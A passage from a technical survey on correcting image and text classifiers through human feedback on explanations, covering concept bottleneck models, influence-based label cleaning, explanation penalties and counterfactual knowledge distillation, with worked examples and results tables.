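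*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that divides street scenes into regions such as sky, trees and buildings. When a person relabels a region, the program finds similar regions in the other images and applies the same correction to them. The researchers report that this reduced annotation work to between a third and a quarter of what standard retraining required. However, the person corrects the model's output, not its explanation. The program also judges similarity by colour and texture, superficial cues that cause many of the errors, so it could apply a correction meant for blue sky to a blue building.

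An annotator's reasons can also help choose the next question. In *Active Learning++* (2020), Ghai, Liao and colleagues train ten models on different samples of the labelled cases. The annotator labels a case and ranks its features by importance. The program then gives more weight to models whose own rankings are closer to the annotator's, and the next question is about the case on which the weighted models disagree most. On census data like that of their income experiment, this method needed about 12 questions to reach an F1 score of 0.54, compared with 26 when all models had equal weight. The annotator was again simulated, this time by a model trained on all the training data, whose rankings were more consistent than a person's are likely to be.

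Marks on an image, whether they are used to make copies or to add a penalty, work best when the shortcut is in a different part of the image from the object being classified, as the grey patch and the agar are. If every 7 were written in blue ink, a mask over the blue pixels would also cover the digit. The annotator would then need a way to object to the colour itself, or to the training images that made it informative.

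## Can people correct concepts or training examples instead?

An ornithologist who accepts the shape of a bird's wing as evidence, but not its colour or texture, cannot express that by marking pixels. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) make a related complaint about text, that a saliency map may show which words mattered to a model but not why.

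The ornithologist could object to the concept "brown wing" in a concept-based explanation, or use an example-based explanation to inspect and correct the training photographs that influenced a prediction.

### Models that predict concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts into the model, which has two parts:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The first part, g, takes the image x and scores each concept on a fixed list, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak". The second part, f, predicts the label ŷ from these scores alone. A user can therefore change a score and see how the predicted label changes. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as the final label, which makes the data more expensive.

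Koh and colleagues tested such models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. Their best concept model got 20% of the birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. They also tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays, with 10 concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis. There, most of the concept models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

They then replaced predicted concept values with true ones, which they call intervening. On the X-rays, supplying two true values per image reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. A program supplied these values from the dataset without error. For the birds, they had also given all members of a species the same concept values, and they describe the results as optimistic.

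Some later tests assume even more knowledge on the part of the person making corrections. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a text classifier labels an image from a caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the classifier most often got wrong. But the program took that concept from the correct class, which someone who needed the model's help would not know.

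### Correcting one value or deleting the concept

Suppose a small concept model separates waterbirds from landbirds. It adds up its concept scores and turns the sum into a probability of "waterbird", as in the income example:

s = −3 + 2 · (webbed feet visible) + 2 · (flat bill) + 4 · (water in background)

Suppose a photograph shows a duck standing on a lawn. With the true values, s would be 1 and the probability of "waterbird" would be 0.73. But g scores the feet in the grass at only 0.1, so s is −0.8, the probability is 0.31, and the model predicts "landbird". When the user sets the feet to 1, the prediction changes to "waterbird". This corrects only one photograph, so the model will make the same mistake the next time g misses a duck's feet.

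A robin beside a lake has a different problem. The model correctly finds no webbed feet, no flat bill and some water, so s is 1 and it answers "waterbird". All three values are true, so the user has none to correct. The fault is in the weight of 4 on water, and the user can remove it for every photograph by deleting the concept. The table shows the probability of "waterbird" for three photographs, using true concept values:

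| Photograph | Original | Water deleted | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lawn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Duck on a lake, feet under water | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Robin beside a lake | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Deleting the water concept corrects the prediction for the robin but makes the prediction for the duck on the lake wrong, because the model had relied on water so much that it gave the bill too little weight. In the last column, we assume that retraining produces s = −2 + 2 · (webbed feet visible) + 3 · (flat bill), which classifies all three correctly.

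### When a true correction makes the answer worse

A loon is a waterbird with a pointed bill. The retrained model has no concept for pointed bills, so during training g may learn to give loons a "flat bill" score of 0.8, because that produces the right label. For a loon with its feet under water, s is 0.4 and the model correctly predicts "waterbird" with a probability of 0.60. A user who knows birds sees that the bill is not flat and sets the score to 0. This lowers s to −2, and the model wrongly predicts "landbird".

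Researchers call this hidden information "leakage." *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concept values. If a loon and a robin have the same true values and the model still tells them apart, its scores must contain information besides the concepts.

Koh and colleagues saw the effect in 2020. They trained some models to predict the concepts and the label together, with a loss equal to the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. When they set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, which gave the concepts very little weight, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error on the label.

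Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) studied what happens when a user corrects only some of the concepts, as most users would. Their bird models had 50 concepts and an extra, unnamed channel for other useful information. Correcting a concept doesn't change this channel. Corrections did more harm when the 50 concepts left out more of the information that determines the species.

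One known remedy is to train the model to do well when all its concepts are correct. With this training, correcting all 50 did reduce the average loss. But when a program corrected them one at a time in random order, 91% of the orders passed through a point where the loss was higher than with no corrections at all. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for every correction that makes things worse:

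max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

This reduced the figure to 51%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The percentages count even tiny increases in loss. At the worst point of an order, the loss averaged only 0.0054 above its starting value without the penalty and 0.0004 above it with it. Harm was therefore common but mild in these models, though a user correcting a single case can't tell whether it is one of the harmful ones.

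*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leaky models can remain accurate and respond well to corrections if a correction does not erase the leaked information. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that leakage can meet the paper's two conditions for being harmless and still cause harm.

### When people make the corrections

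All of these results come from programs that know the true concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave people sliders for changing the concept values. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model's help. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack, with a model's advice on every move after the first game. Half of the players had sliders for concepts such as the total value of their cards.

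Seven of the doctors used the sliders. They made 93 changes, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Of the 52 Blackjack players with sliders, 23 used them. People usually made the concept values more accurate, but the model's answers improved only for a version of the Blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Players who used the sliders did not choose significantly better moves than players who had none (p = 0.27). Showing the concepts without sliders did help, compared with showing only the model's advice (p = 0.042).

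Furby and colleagues conclude that the models did not weigh the concepts the way people do. But the researchers classified about half of the doctors' slider changes and two thirds of the players' as adjustments rather than clear corrections, and participants often made these adjustments to see how the model would react. Accuracy after such experiments is a poor measure of how well the model responds to a deliberate correction. With only 12 doctors, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

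### Deleting concepts and retraining

Concept models can learn shortcuts too. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds that predicted the species in the training images but not in the test images. An ordinary network got 63% of the test images wrong and the best concept models got 48% wrong, so predicting concepts first reduced the errors caused by the shortcut but did not eliminate them.

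Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, let people delete the concepts behind a shortcut. They give two reasons why deletion alone may not be enough. The model may have neglected better evidence, as with the duck on the lake, or the remaining concepts may still contain some of the deleted information. Ordinary retraining can also fail, because the training data still reward the shortcut. Their method, CBDebug, therefore changes the data in three steps before it retrains the model:

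1. Label: the program records how strongly each training image shows the deleted concepts. A single deletion thereby yields information about every image.
2. Reweight: images that go against the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, count for more in training, and images that follow it count for less.
3. Augment: the program mixes the deleted concepts into images that follow the shortcut and leaves the labels alone. For example, it may paste a patch of bamboo onto a photograph of a waterbird on water.

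To find the weights, the program shuffles the labels among the images, which breaks any link between label and background. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that a given pair of label and concept scores comes from the shuffled data. The image's weight is η / (1 − η). With a perfect classifier, this would equal

P(label) · P(concepts) / P(label and concepts together)

On Waterbirds, the dataset from the yes-or-no study, 1,113 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds and 3,554 have land in the background. If the two were unrelated, about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 images would show waterbirds on land. Only 56 do, so each should get a weight of about 14.7. After one participant's deletions, their average weight was 7.1. The program's weights raised the share of waterbirds seen on land from 5% to about 39% and lowered the share for landbirds from 95% to about 88%,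 so the background became much less informative about the type of bird but could still serve as a shortcut.

Six computer science graduate students took part in debugging sessions. Each reviewed two kinds of model, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net's concepts are types of image patch, and the students saw ten examples of each. Post-hoc CBM's concepts are words or short phrases such as "forest". The students did this for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs in which being indoors or outdoors is a shortcut. The table shows accuracy in the group of images on which each model did worst:

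| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Deleted, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 concepts and can rely on those that remain, while Post-hoc CBM uses only 10 to 30. After ordinary retraining, the shortcut returned through a different concept, with "water" replacing "beach" and "sea" among the strongest concepts for waterbirds.

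CBDebug did best in all four columns, and average accuracy also rose. But the largest gain is the least certain, because the 51.9% figure has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions and reweighting without augmentation did slightly better, at 55.6%.

The sessions also made the shortcuts easy to find. The instructions explained shortcuts with the example of wolves in snow, and the researchers had put scenery words on Post-hoc CBM's list. Even so, two students reviewing the same model agreed on only 51% of the verbal concepts for Waterbirds and 45% for MetaShift. For image patches, they agreed on 98% and 82%.

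CBDebug again improved accuracy in the worst-performing group when a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose which verbal concepts to delete. On a set of face images where gender can serve as a shortcut for predicting hair colour, accuracy in that group rose from 9% to 51%, though average accuracy fell from 76% to 69%.

Anyone who deletes a concept because of its name has to trust the name. After CBDebug retrained the hair colour model, its five strongest concepts for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house". The "granite" score may be responding to dark tones, but a reviewer can't tell from the word. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that correcting concept values also depends on the names. Corrections raised a bird model's accuracy from 76% to 83%, even though they made 10% of its right answers wrong. When the researchers shuffled which name belonged to which score,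 the same kind of correction lowered accuracy to 54%.

### Relabelling the training cases

An annotator can also skip the concepts and go to the training data. The direct way to find out which training cases led to a prediction is to remove each case in turn, retrain the model and compare the results, which takes far too long. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. If a training case z counted for slightly more, the loss on a new case x would change in proportion to

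−∇ℓ(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Each ∇ℓ describes how the loss on a case responds to small changes in the model's weights. The matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. In a model with a single weight, both gradients and H are ordinary numbers. If the gradients are 0.4 for x and 0.5 for z, and H is 0.2, the result is −1. Because the result is negative, z lowers the loss on x and so supports x's label.

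*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) uses influence to clean up wrong labels. Its method, CINCER, checks each newly labelled case as it arrives. Suppose an annotator labels a photograph of a gull "landbird", but the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.8 and "landbird" 0.2. The difference of 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.2, so CINCER treats the label as suspicious. It then finds the training case labelled "waterbird" that most lowers the model's probability for the new label, and shows the annotator both photographs. If the older one also shows a gull, the new label is probably wrong. If it shows a robin, the older label is wrong and has distorted the model's prediction. The annotator can relabel either photograph or both.

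Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five datasets after changing 20% of the training labels at random. It cleaned 33% to 80% more cases than methods that did not let the annotator relabel older cases. It detected about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods, and only about 5% of its questions involved no wrong label.

These are good results, but the experiments had no human annotators, and random mistakes are easier to expose than systematic ones. If an annotator labels every gull "landbird", the earlier gull examples will have the same wrong label and make the mistake look correct. Of the 15 earlier studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, three used explanations to find wrong labels that researchers had planted. All three simulated the annotator and used logistic regression. Explanations can also help check labels that a program produced. *InfFeed* (2024)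 uses influence functions to choose which of these labels annotators should review.

Teso and colleagues found that the standard influence calculation ranked the training cases unreliably. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where H is positive in every direction, but neural network training usually stops somewhere else. In the example with one weight, changing H from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the result to −2, and changing it to −0.1 makes it +2, so a supporting case appears to be an opposing one. With many weights, such errors also change the order of the cases. CINCER replaces H with a related matrix that cannot become negative and computes it only for the network's last layer. This change exposed more of the wrong labels. An annotator who sees only the selected photograph could not tell that the ranking was bad.

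Relabelling also can't remove a shortcut if the labels are correct, as with the wolves in snow. Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, therefore ask the user to judge the influential cases instead of relabelling them. Their model predicts whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. It had learned to predict "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first, as in "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

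The user sees such a pair along with the training pairs that most influenced the model's answer, and rates from 1 to 5 how similar each one is, meaning whether it has the same kind of overlap. For each training pair, the program writes ten times that number of variants by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into another language and back. It then trains the model further on the variants. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it:

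| Second sentence | Before | User's ratings | Top rating for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses words from the first | 1% | 21% | 4% |
| Is an unbroken stretch of the first | 1% | 19% | 4% |
| Is a grammatical unit of the first | 6% | 42% | 32% |

The ratings made a large difference for the first two types, but accuracy was still below the 50% expected from guessing. On pairs where the second sentence does follow, accuracy fell by up to 8 points. In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) had already trained a model further on influential cases without human feedback, and gained 2.5% on the same test set.

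A single expert gave all the ratings in the HILDIF experiment, and the improvement depended on five starting pairs the researchers had picked because they contained the suspected fault. With randomly chosen pairs, the ratings brought little or no improvement, probably because most of the influential cases were hard to compare with those pairs. The examples helped correct a fault the researchers already knew about, but an annotator who did not suspect it would have had trouble choosing suitable pairs.

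## Does the model change, or only its explanation?

The gradient penalty and CRAYON's yes-or-no answers both correct a model by training it to produce better explanations. Their loss has the form

prediction error + λ · explanation error

where the explanation error measures how far the model's explanation departs from what the annotator approved. Training can lower this second term by making the model stop using the shortcut. It can also lower it by changing the model in a way that affects only the explanation, while the shortcut continues to drive the decisions. Giving up the shortcut usually raises the prediction error on the training images, because the shortcut predicts their labels well. Changing only the explanation doesn't, so it can give the lower total.

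An annotator can't tell from the new explanations whether the model changed or only its explanations did. Dembinsky and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

### A slope of zero at every training image

Suppose a model has to tell 3s from 7s. In the training images, every 3 has a black patch (brightness u = 0) and every 7 has a white one (u = 1). The following two models use only the patch, and s is the log-odds of "7":

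- Straight model: s = 6u − 3
- Wavy model: s = 6 · (u − sin(2πu) / 2π) − 3

| Brightness u | Probability of "7" in both models | Slope of the straight model | Slope of the wavy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 6 | 0 |

Both models classify every training image correctly for the same wrong reason, and adding a white patch to a 3 makes both classify it as a 7. Ross and colleagues' penalty is the square of (1 − 2p) times the slope. On every training image, it is about 29.5 for the straight model and 0 for the wavy one. A gradient saliency map of the wavy model would also show the patch as unimportant. The gradient measures only how the output responds to a very small change in the patch's brightness, and the wavy model's output changes at brightness levels that no training image has.

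This can happen in real training, as Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) showed in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They trained a small neural network to classify points in a plane and penalised its gradient in the vertical direction so that it would ignore height. The boundary between the classes ran vertically near each training point, as intended, but curved between the points, so a point's height still affected the answer. The boundary became straight only when they also penalised large weights heavily, which smoothed the model.

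Heo and colleagues also proved a result of this kind for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models. Even if the gradient is exactly zero at every training point, the output still varies with the irrelevant feature unless the model is very smooth. Smoothing affects the relevant features too, so it can reduce accuracy. *Right for Better Reasons* similarly objects that input gradients only approximate the model's decision boundary.

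To fix this, Heo and colleagues alter the marked region during training and require the right answer each time, much as CAIPI does with its copies. This would expose the wavy model as soon as a 3 got a white patch. The method works less well when there are many irrelevant features. In a linear example, one relevant feature equals the answer plus some noise, and D irrelevant features each equal the answer exactly. After training with random alterations, the relevant feature has a weight of K / (K + D), where K increases as the noise decreases. If K is 10, the weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features but only 0.1 with 90. Combining alterations with the gradient penalty worked best, reducing the error rate by 20–90% compared with the best earlier method.

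### Hiding the evidence in another layer

A deep network can also satisfy the explanation term in one layer while its other layers work as before. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, where they trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and penalised it when its attention did not match the words marked as evidence. Attention weights control how much each word contributes to the calculations in a layer, and this penalty used only the top layer's weights. In a stricter version, the researchers combined the attention weights of all layers and forced the explanation error down almost to its minimum.

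They then measured plausibility with several attribution methods, including some that had played no part in training. On this scale, a random ranking of the words would score 50:

| Attribution method | No penalty | Penalty on the top layer | Strict penalty on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention combined over all layers | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
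| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

The penalty on the top layer more than doubled the plausibility of the explanation it targeted and hardly affected the others. The classifier also did slightly better on reviews from four other collections, with an average F1 score of 91.0 instead of 90.1. Ferreira and colleagues observe that fewer training runs ended with a poor model, which raised the average. Better evidence is a less likely explanation, because the other attribution methods give little sign that the evidence had changed.

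With the strict penalty, all four methods showed that the model relied more on the marked words, so the model itself did change. But its average F1 score on the other collections fell to 88.1, perhaps because the marked words left out context that it needed. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one pretrained model and one task, but their check is still useful elsewhere because anyone can examine a corrected model with an attribution method that its training did not optimise.

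### An early warning from X-rays

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of medical images, had already found that plausible explanations and good predictions did not necessarily go together. The researchers had initially assumed that better saliency maps would go with better predictions on new data.

In one of their tests, a model had to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from the front or the back. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test data 90% came from the other. A model that relied on the view would therefore have an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Doctors had marked the affected regions, and several methods used these marks to discourage the model from using the rest of the image:

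| Training | AUROC | Overlap of saliency map and marked region |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask is another gradient penalty. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the marked region and penalises the network if its internal activations differ between the shuffled image and the original. GradMask produced the best maps, but its predictions were no better than chance. ActDiff predicted best, even though its maps overlapped with the marked regions slightly less than the uncorrected model's.

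Viviano and colleagues suggest that features inside the marked region may also carry the shortcut, since nothing in these methods prevents it. For example, the view from which an X-ray is taken affects how the lungs look as well as the shoulders. They also found that correction can do harm when there is no shortcut to remove. ActDiff lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60 when the view was unrelated to the disease. Their datasets were small and the shifts extreme, so they don't rule out a closer relationship between maps and predictions elsewhere.

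### Three shortcuts and four ways to correct them

In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues published a more controlled comparison. They pasted pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto small photographs of animals and vehicles, and trained models to name the garment. Each version of the dataset had 20,000 training images and one of three shortcuts:

- Patch: a coloured square in the upper left corner.
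- Background: the kind of photograph behind the garment.
- Colour: a tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the garment's label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. There were ten kinds of garment, so a random cue would match in 10%. A clean version had no shortcut.

The researchers trained one neural network from scratch and used another that had already been trained on a large collection of photographs. The first, ResNet18, is a convolutional network, which analyses small neighbourhoods of pixels and combines the results. The second is a vision transformer, which divides the image into squares and relates them through attention. No annotators took part, because the program that pasted the garments had their exact outlines, which could serve as rationales.

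Four objectives used the outlines in different ways:

| Objective | What it adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The prediction error on a copy that shows only the garment, on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for favouring any label when the garment is covered |
| Invariance | The share of the attribution that falls outside the garment |
| Alignment | 1 minus the similarity between the attribution map and the garment's outline |

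Sufficiency and uncertainty change the images the model trains on, while invariance and alignment act on its gradient attributions. A combined version used all four.

Dembinsky and colleagues then measured four things:

1. Robustness is the model's accuracy on test images in which the cue is random.
2. Reliance is its accuracy on images that show only the garment minus its accuracy on images that show only the cue. If these are 80% and 30%, the result is +50 points.
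3. Plausibility is the share of the attribution that falls inside the garment.
4. Faithfulness compares two orders of erasing pixels. If the map is faithful, the answer should change soon when the program erases the most important pixels first, and late when it starts with the least important.

Sufficiency improved robustness most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and also shifted reliance towards the garment. Invariance and alignment raised plausibility by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Even this accuracy gain is a generous estimate, because for each objective the researchers reported the λ that gave the best accuracy with random cues. Someone with only the biased images could not have chosen λ this way.

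Plausibility improved mainly in gradient-based maps, the kind that training had optimised. The gains were weaker and less consistent in LIME and other methods that hide parts of the image and observe how the prediction changes. This resembles Ferreira and colleagues' result with text and suggests that part of the improvement was only in the map, not in the model.

Faithfulness followed no clear pattern. When the background matched the label in 95% of images, sufficiency made ResNet18 more robust and more reliant on the garment, yet faithfulness fell with all six attribution methods tested. In another case, the combined version corrected a strong patch shortcut, but Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps moved further towards the garment than the model's behaviour did. A high faithfulness score does not show that a correction worked, because an uncorrected model can also get one if its map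 highlights the patch it uses.

None of the objectives helped much when the shortcut was weak or absent. When robustness improved, accuracy often fell on test images that still contained the shortcut, as in the sugar beet study. The vision transformer gave similar results but had less room to improve because it started out better.

### Why the colour shortcut survived

Sufficiency did well against patches and strong background shortcuts because a garment-only copy contains neither. But a tint also covers the garment, so it remains in the copy. If 95% of the shirts in the training images are reddish, 95% of the cut-out shirts are too, and a model can still use red to predict "shirt". The copies also add more examples in which the shortcut works.

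Invariance and alignment cannot rule out colour either, since a model that responds to the red of a shirt can have all its attribution inside the outline. In the experiment, they did better relative to sufficiency on colour than on the other shortcuts, but their gains were still small and inconsistent. Copies with random tints would break the link between colour and label, but somebody would have to know that colour was the problem to ask for them.

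### Asking a teacher about altered images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) avoids outlines by asking about altered images. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. It starts with a trained model and repeats these steps:

1. Alter: a program that generates images changes a training image until the model gives a different answer. It keeps the change small and the image realistic.
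2. Judge: a teacher compares the two images and decides whether the property that defines the class has really changed.
3. Add: if it has not, the program adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain: the model learns from the enlarged data.

Suppose a model should recognise smiles but has learned to rely on a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces. The program alters a face that isn't smiling until the model classifies it as smiling. If only the watermark has become bolder, the teacher labels the face as still not smiling. The program then adds this face to the training data, which lacked serious faces with bold watermarks. The teacher doesn't need to know that the model was relying on the watermark.

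One can also use the teacher's answers to decide when to stop. Feedback accuracy is the share of altered images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. It should rise as the model learns to use the right evidence, whereas accuracy on held-out images with the same shortcut may not.

Bender and colleagues intend people to be able to act as teachers, but they call this impractical for experiments that need feedback on thousands of images. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), they took the role themselves for a model that classified ovarian follicles as resting or growing. The model had relied on the follicle's size instead of its cells. After three rounds with 100 altered images each, the program tried to remove cells when turning a growing follicle into a resting one, whereas before it had only changed the size. This is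 encouraging, but the researchers had no unbiased test data for the follicles and reported only examples.

### Correction with eight counterexamples

Also in 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods under difficult conditions. They used artificial squares, two sets of faces, tissue samples from two hospitals, and the follicles. Each set except the follicles came in two versions, making nine datasets in all, and each version had only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the most biased versions, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images, leaving eight training and two validation images in each group where it didn't, such as serious faces with bold watermarks.

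Before correction, the model trained on the most biased set of watermarked faces correctly classified 94% of the validation images, but only 51% of a test set with equal numbers of images from each group, and 7% of the images in its worst group. Many of the models also classified all their training images correctly, including the exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that large models may memorise such exceptions instead of learning the relevant features.

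Two of the methods do not use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, compare the network's internal activations for images with and without the shortcut to find a direction that represents it. P-ClArC removes this direction from the activations. RR-ClArC adds a penalty for being sensitive to it:

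λ · (gradient · direction)²

The table shows results averaged over the nine datasets, with true group labels for the methods that need them. A group label records an image's class and whether the image has the shortcut cue.

| Method | Needs group labels | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | yes | 68.8% | 35.8% |
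| Group DRO | yes | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | yes | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | yes | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | no | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its lead over RR-ClArC was smaller in the worst group. On one version of the tissue samples, CFKD's average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and its accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The altered images looked realistic to them, but judging such images properly takes expert knowledge of tissue.

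Delzer and Bender simulated the teacher in this study with a second neural network, which they had trained on data without the shortcut. The program made four altered images for each training and validation image, so a person would have had to judge about 4,000 of them per dataset. The simulated teacher also gave CFKD knowledge from unbiased data, which somebody with only the biased images would not have. A human expert might supply that knowledge, but would also make mistakes and get tired.

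The comparison was not independent either, since both researchers had worked on CFKD. They acknowledge that their design probably disadvantaged DFR, because it works better with separate data for retraining. On the other hand, they tuned P-ClArC and RR-ClArC extensively but mostly used default settings for CFKD.

### When two images decide

The methods that need group labels are hard to apply to real data, because usually nobody has recorded which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels by clustering explanation maps with SpRAy, but got usable results for only five of the nine datasets. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average accuracy on the most biased watermarked faces fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On the follicles it fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%.

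Choosing settings was also difficult. The researchers tried many versions of P-ClArC and RR-ClArC and kept the one with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. When a group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a corrected model is right on only 30% of the cases in such a group, it still has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. Out of 100 settings of this quality, an average of nine would therefore look perfect on that group.

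Bad choices of this kind affected the results. On one set of faces, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when acting on the first layer, but best on the test images when acting on the sixth. RR-ClArC's poor result on the watermarked faces had a similar cause. At least one of its 20 best settings by validation accuracy would have done about as well as the best model with true labels, but a worse one scored higher on the mislabelled validation images. Group DRO had fewer settings to choose from and gave steadier results.

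### How the two studies fit together

Dembinsky and colleagues found that penalties on attributions improved attribution maps much more than model behaviour. Delzer and Bender found that explanation-based methods generally outperformed the others. These findings are compatible because "explanation-based" covers very different uses of an explanation. CFKD, the leading method in Delzer and Bender's study, uses explanations to create new training images and does not train the model to produce better-looking maps. It is closer to sufficiency, the best objective in Dembinsky and colleagues' study, than to invariance or alignment, because CFKD and sufficiency both change the training data.

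CFKD can also address the colour problem. In the tissue samples, the shortcut was a difference in tint between two hospitals. An altered image can have a new tint but the same cells, and the teacher only has to recognise that the diagnosis is the same. CFKD raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% on the more biased version of this dataset, but it failed on the other version.

RR-ClArC fits this account less easily, because it penalises a gradient and still came second. But its penalty applies to a direction that represents the shortcut, and it calculates that direction from labelled examples. Invariance penalises attribution to everything outside an outline, whether or not it relates to the shortcut. RR-ClArC's better results may come from this more precise target, or from the more severe shortcuts in Delzer and Bender's data, which left more to correct. The studies share no correction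 method or dataset, so the sizes of their gains cannot be compared. Together they give good reason to doubt penalties on pixel attributions, but not to dismiss every method that uses a gradient.

### Testing a corrected model

An overseer who receives a corrected model should ask how it behaves on images that nobody used to train it or choose its settings, because better saliency maps alone don't show that the model has changed.

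The most direct test uses shifted data, in which the cue no longer goes with the label. The cue can be random, as in Dembinsky and colleagues' test, or reversed, as in Viviano and colleagues' X-rays. Reversal makes reliance on the cue very obvious, because a model that depends on it will do worse than guessing. The overseer should compare the results with those of the uncorrected model and accept some loss of accuracy on the old kind of data. Images from another hospital are a good test only if the cue differs there. If no shifted data exist, someone can make some by changing the cue in existing images, but a model may fail on these just because they look unnatural.

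Masked inputs show what evidence the model can use. With ten classes, a model that ignores the shortcut should be right about 10% of the time on images that show only the cue. Its accuracy on images that show only the object should stay the same or rise. Both figures are necessary, because a correction can lower accuracy on the cue by making the model worse at everything, as the uncertainty objective sometimes did. The shape of the mask must not reveal the class, so Dembinsky and colleagues filled the hole left by the garment with a plain colour when they tested the background alone. If the cue is a tint, a cut-out object still has it, so the overseer should also ask for the same objects in different tints.

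The overseer should also see the accuracy for each combination of label and cue, since the average can rise while accuracy in one group falls. On one set of faces, DFR raised the average across groups from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered accuracy in the worst group from 38.2% to 35.8%. Each group also needs enough cases. If a model is right on about 60% of a group, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way with 25 cases, 10 with 100, and 5 with 400. Even 400 cases in a group would barely be enough to detect an improvement of 4.8 points.

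## How good are the corrections that people give?

Researchers have tested many correction methods using a program in place of human annotators. The program is given the location of the grey patch, or a list of the wrong labels, so its corrections are always right. Real annotators misread questions, get tired and form opinions of the model, any of which can affect what they mark.

### Simulated and real annotators

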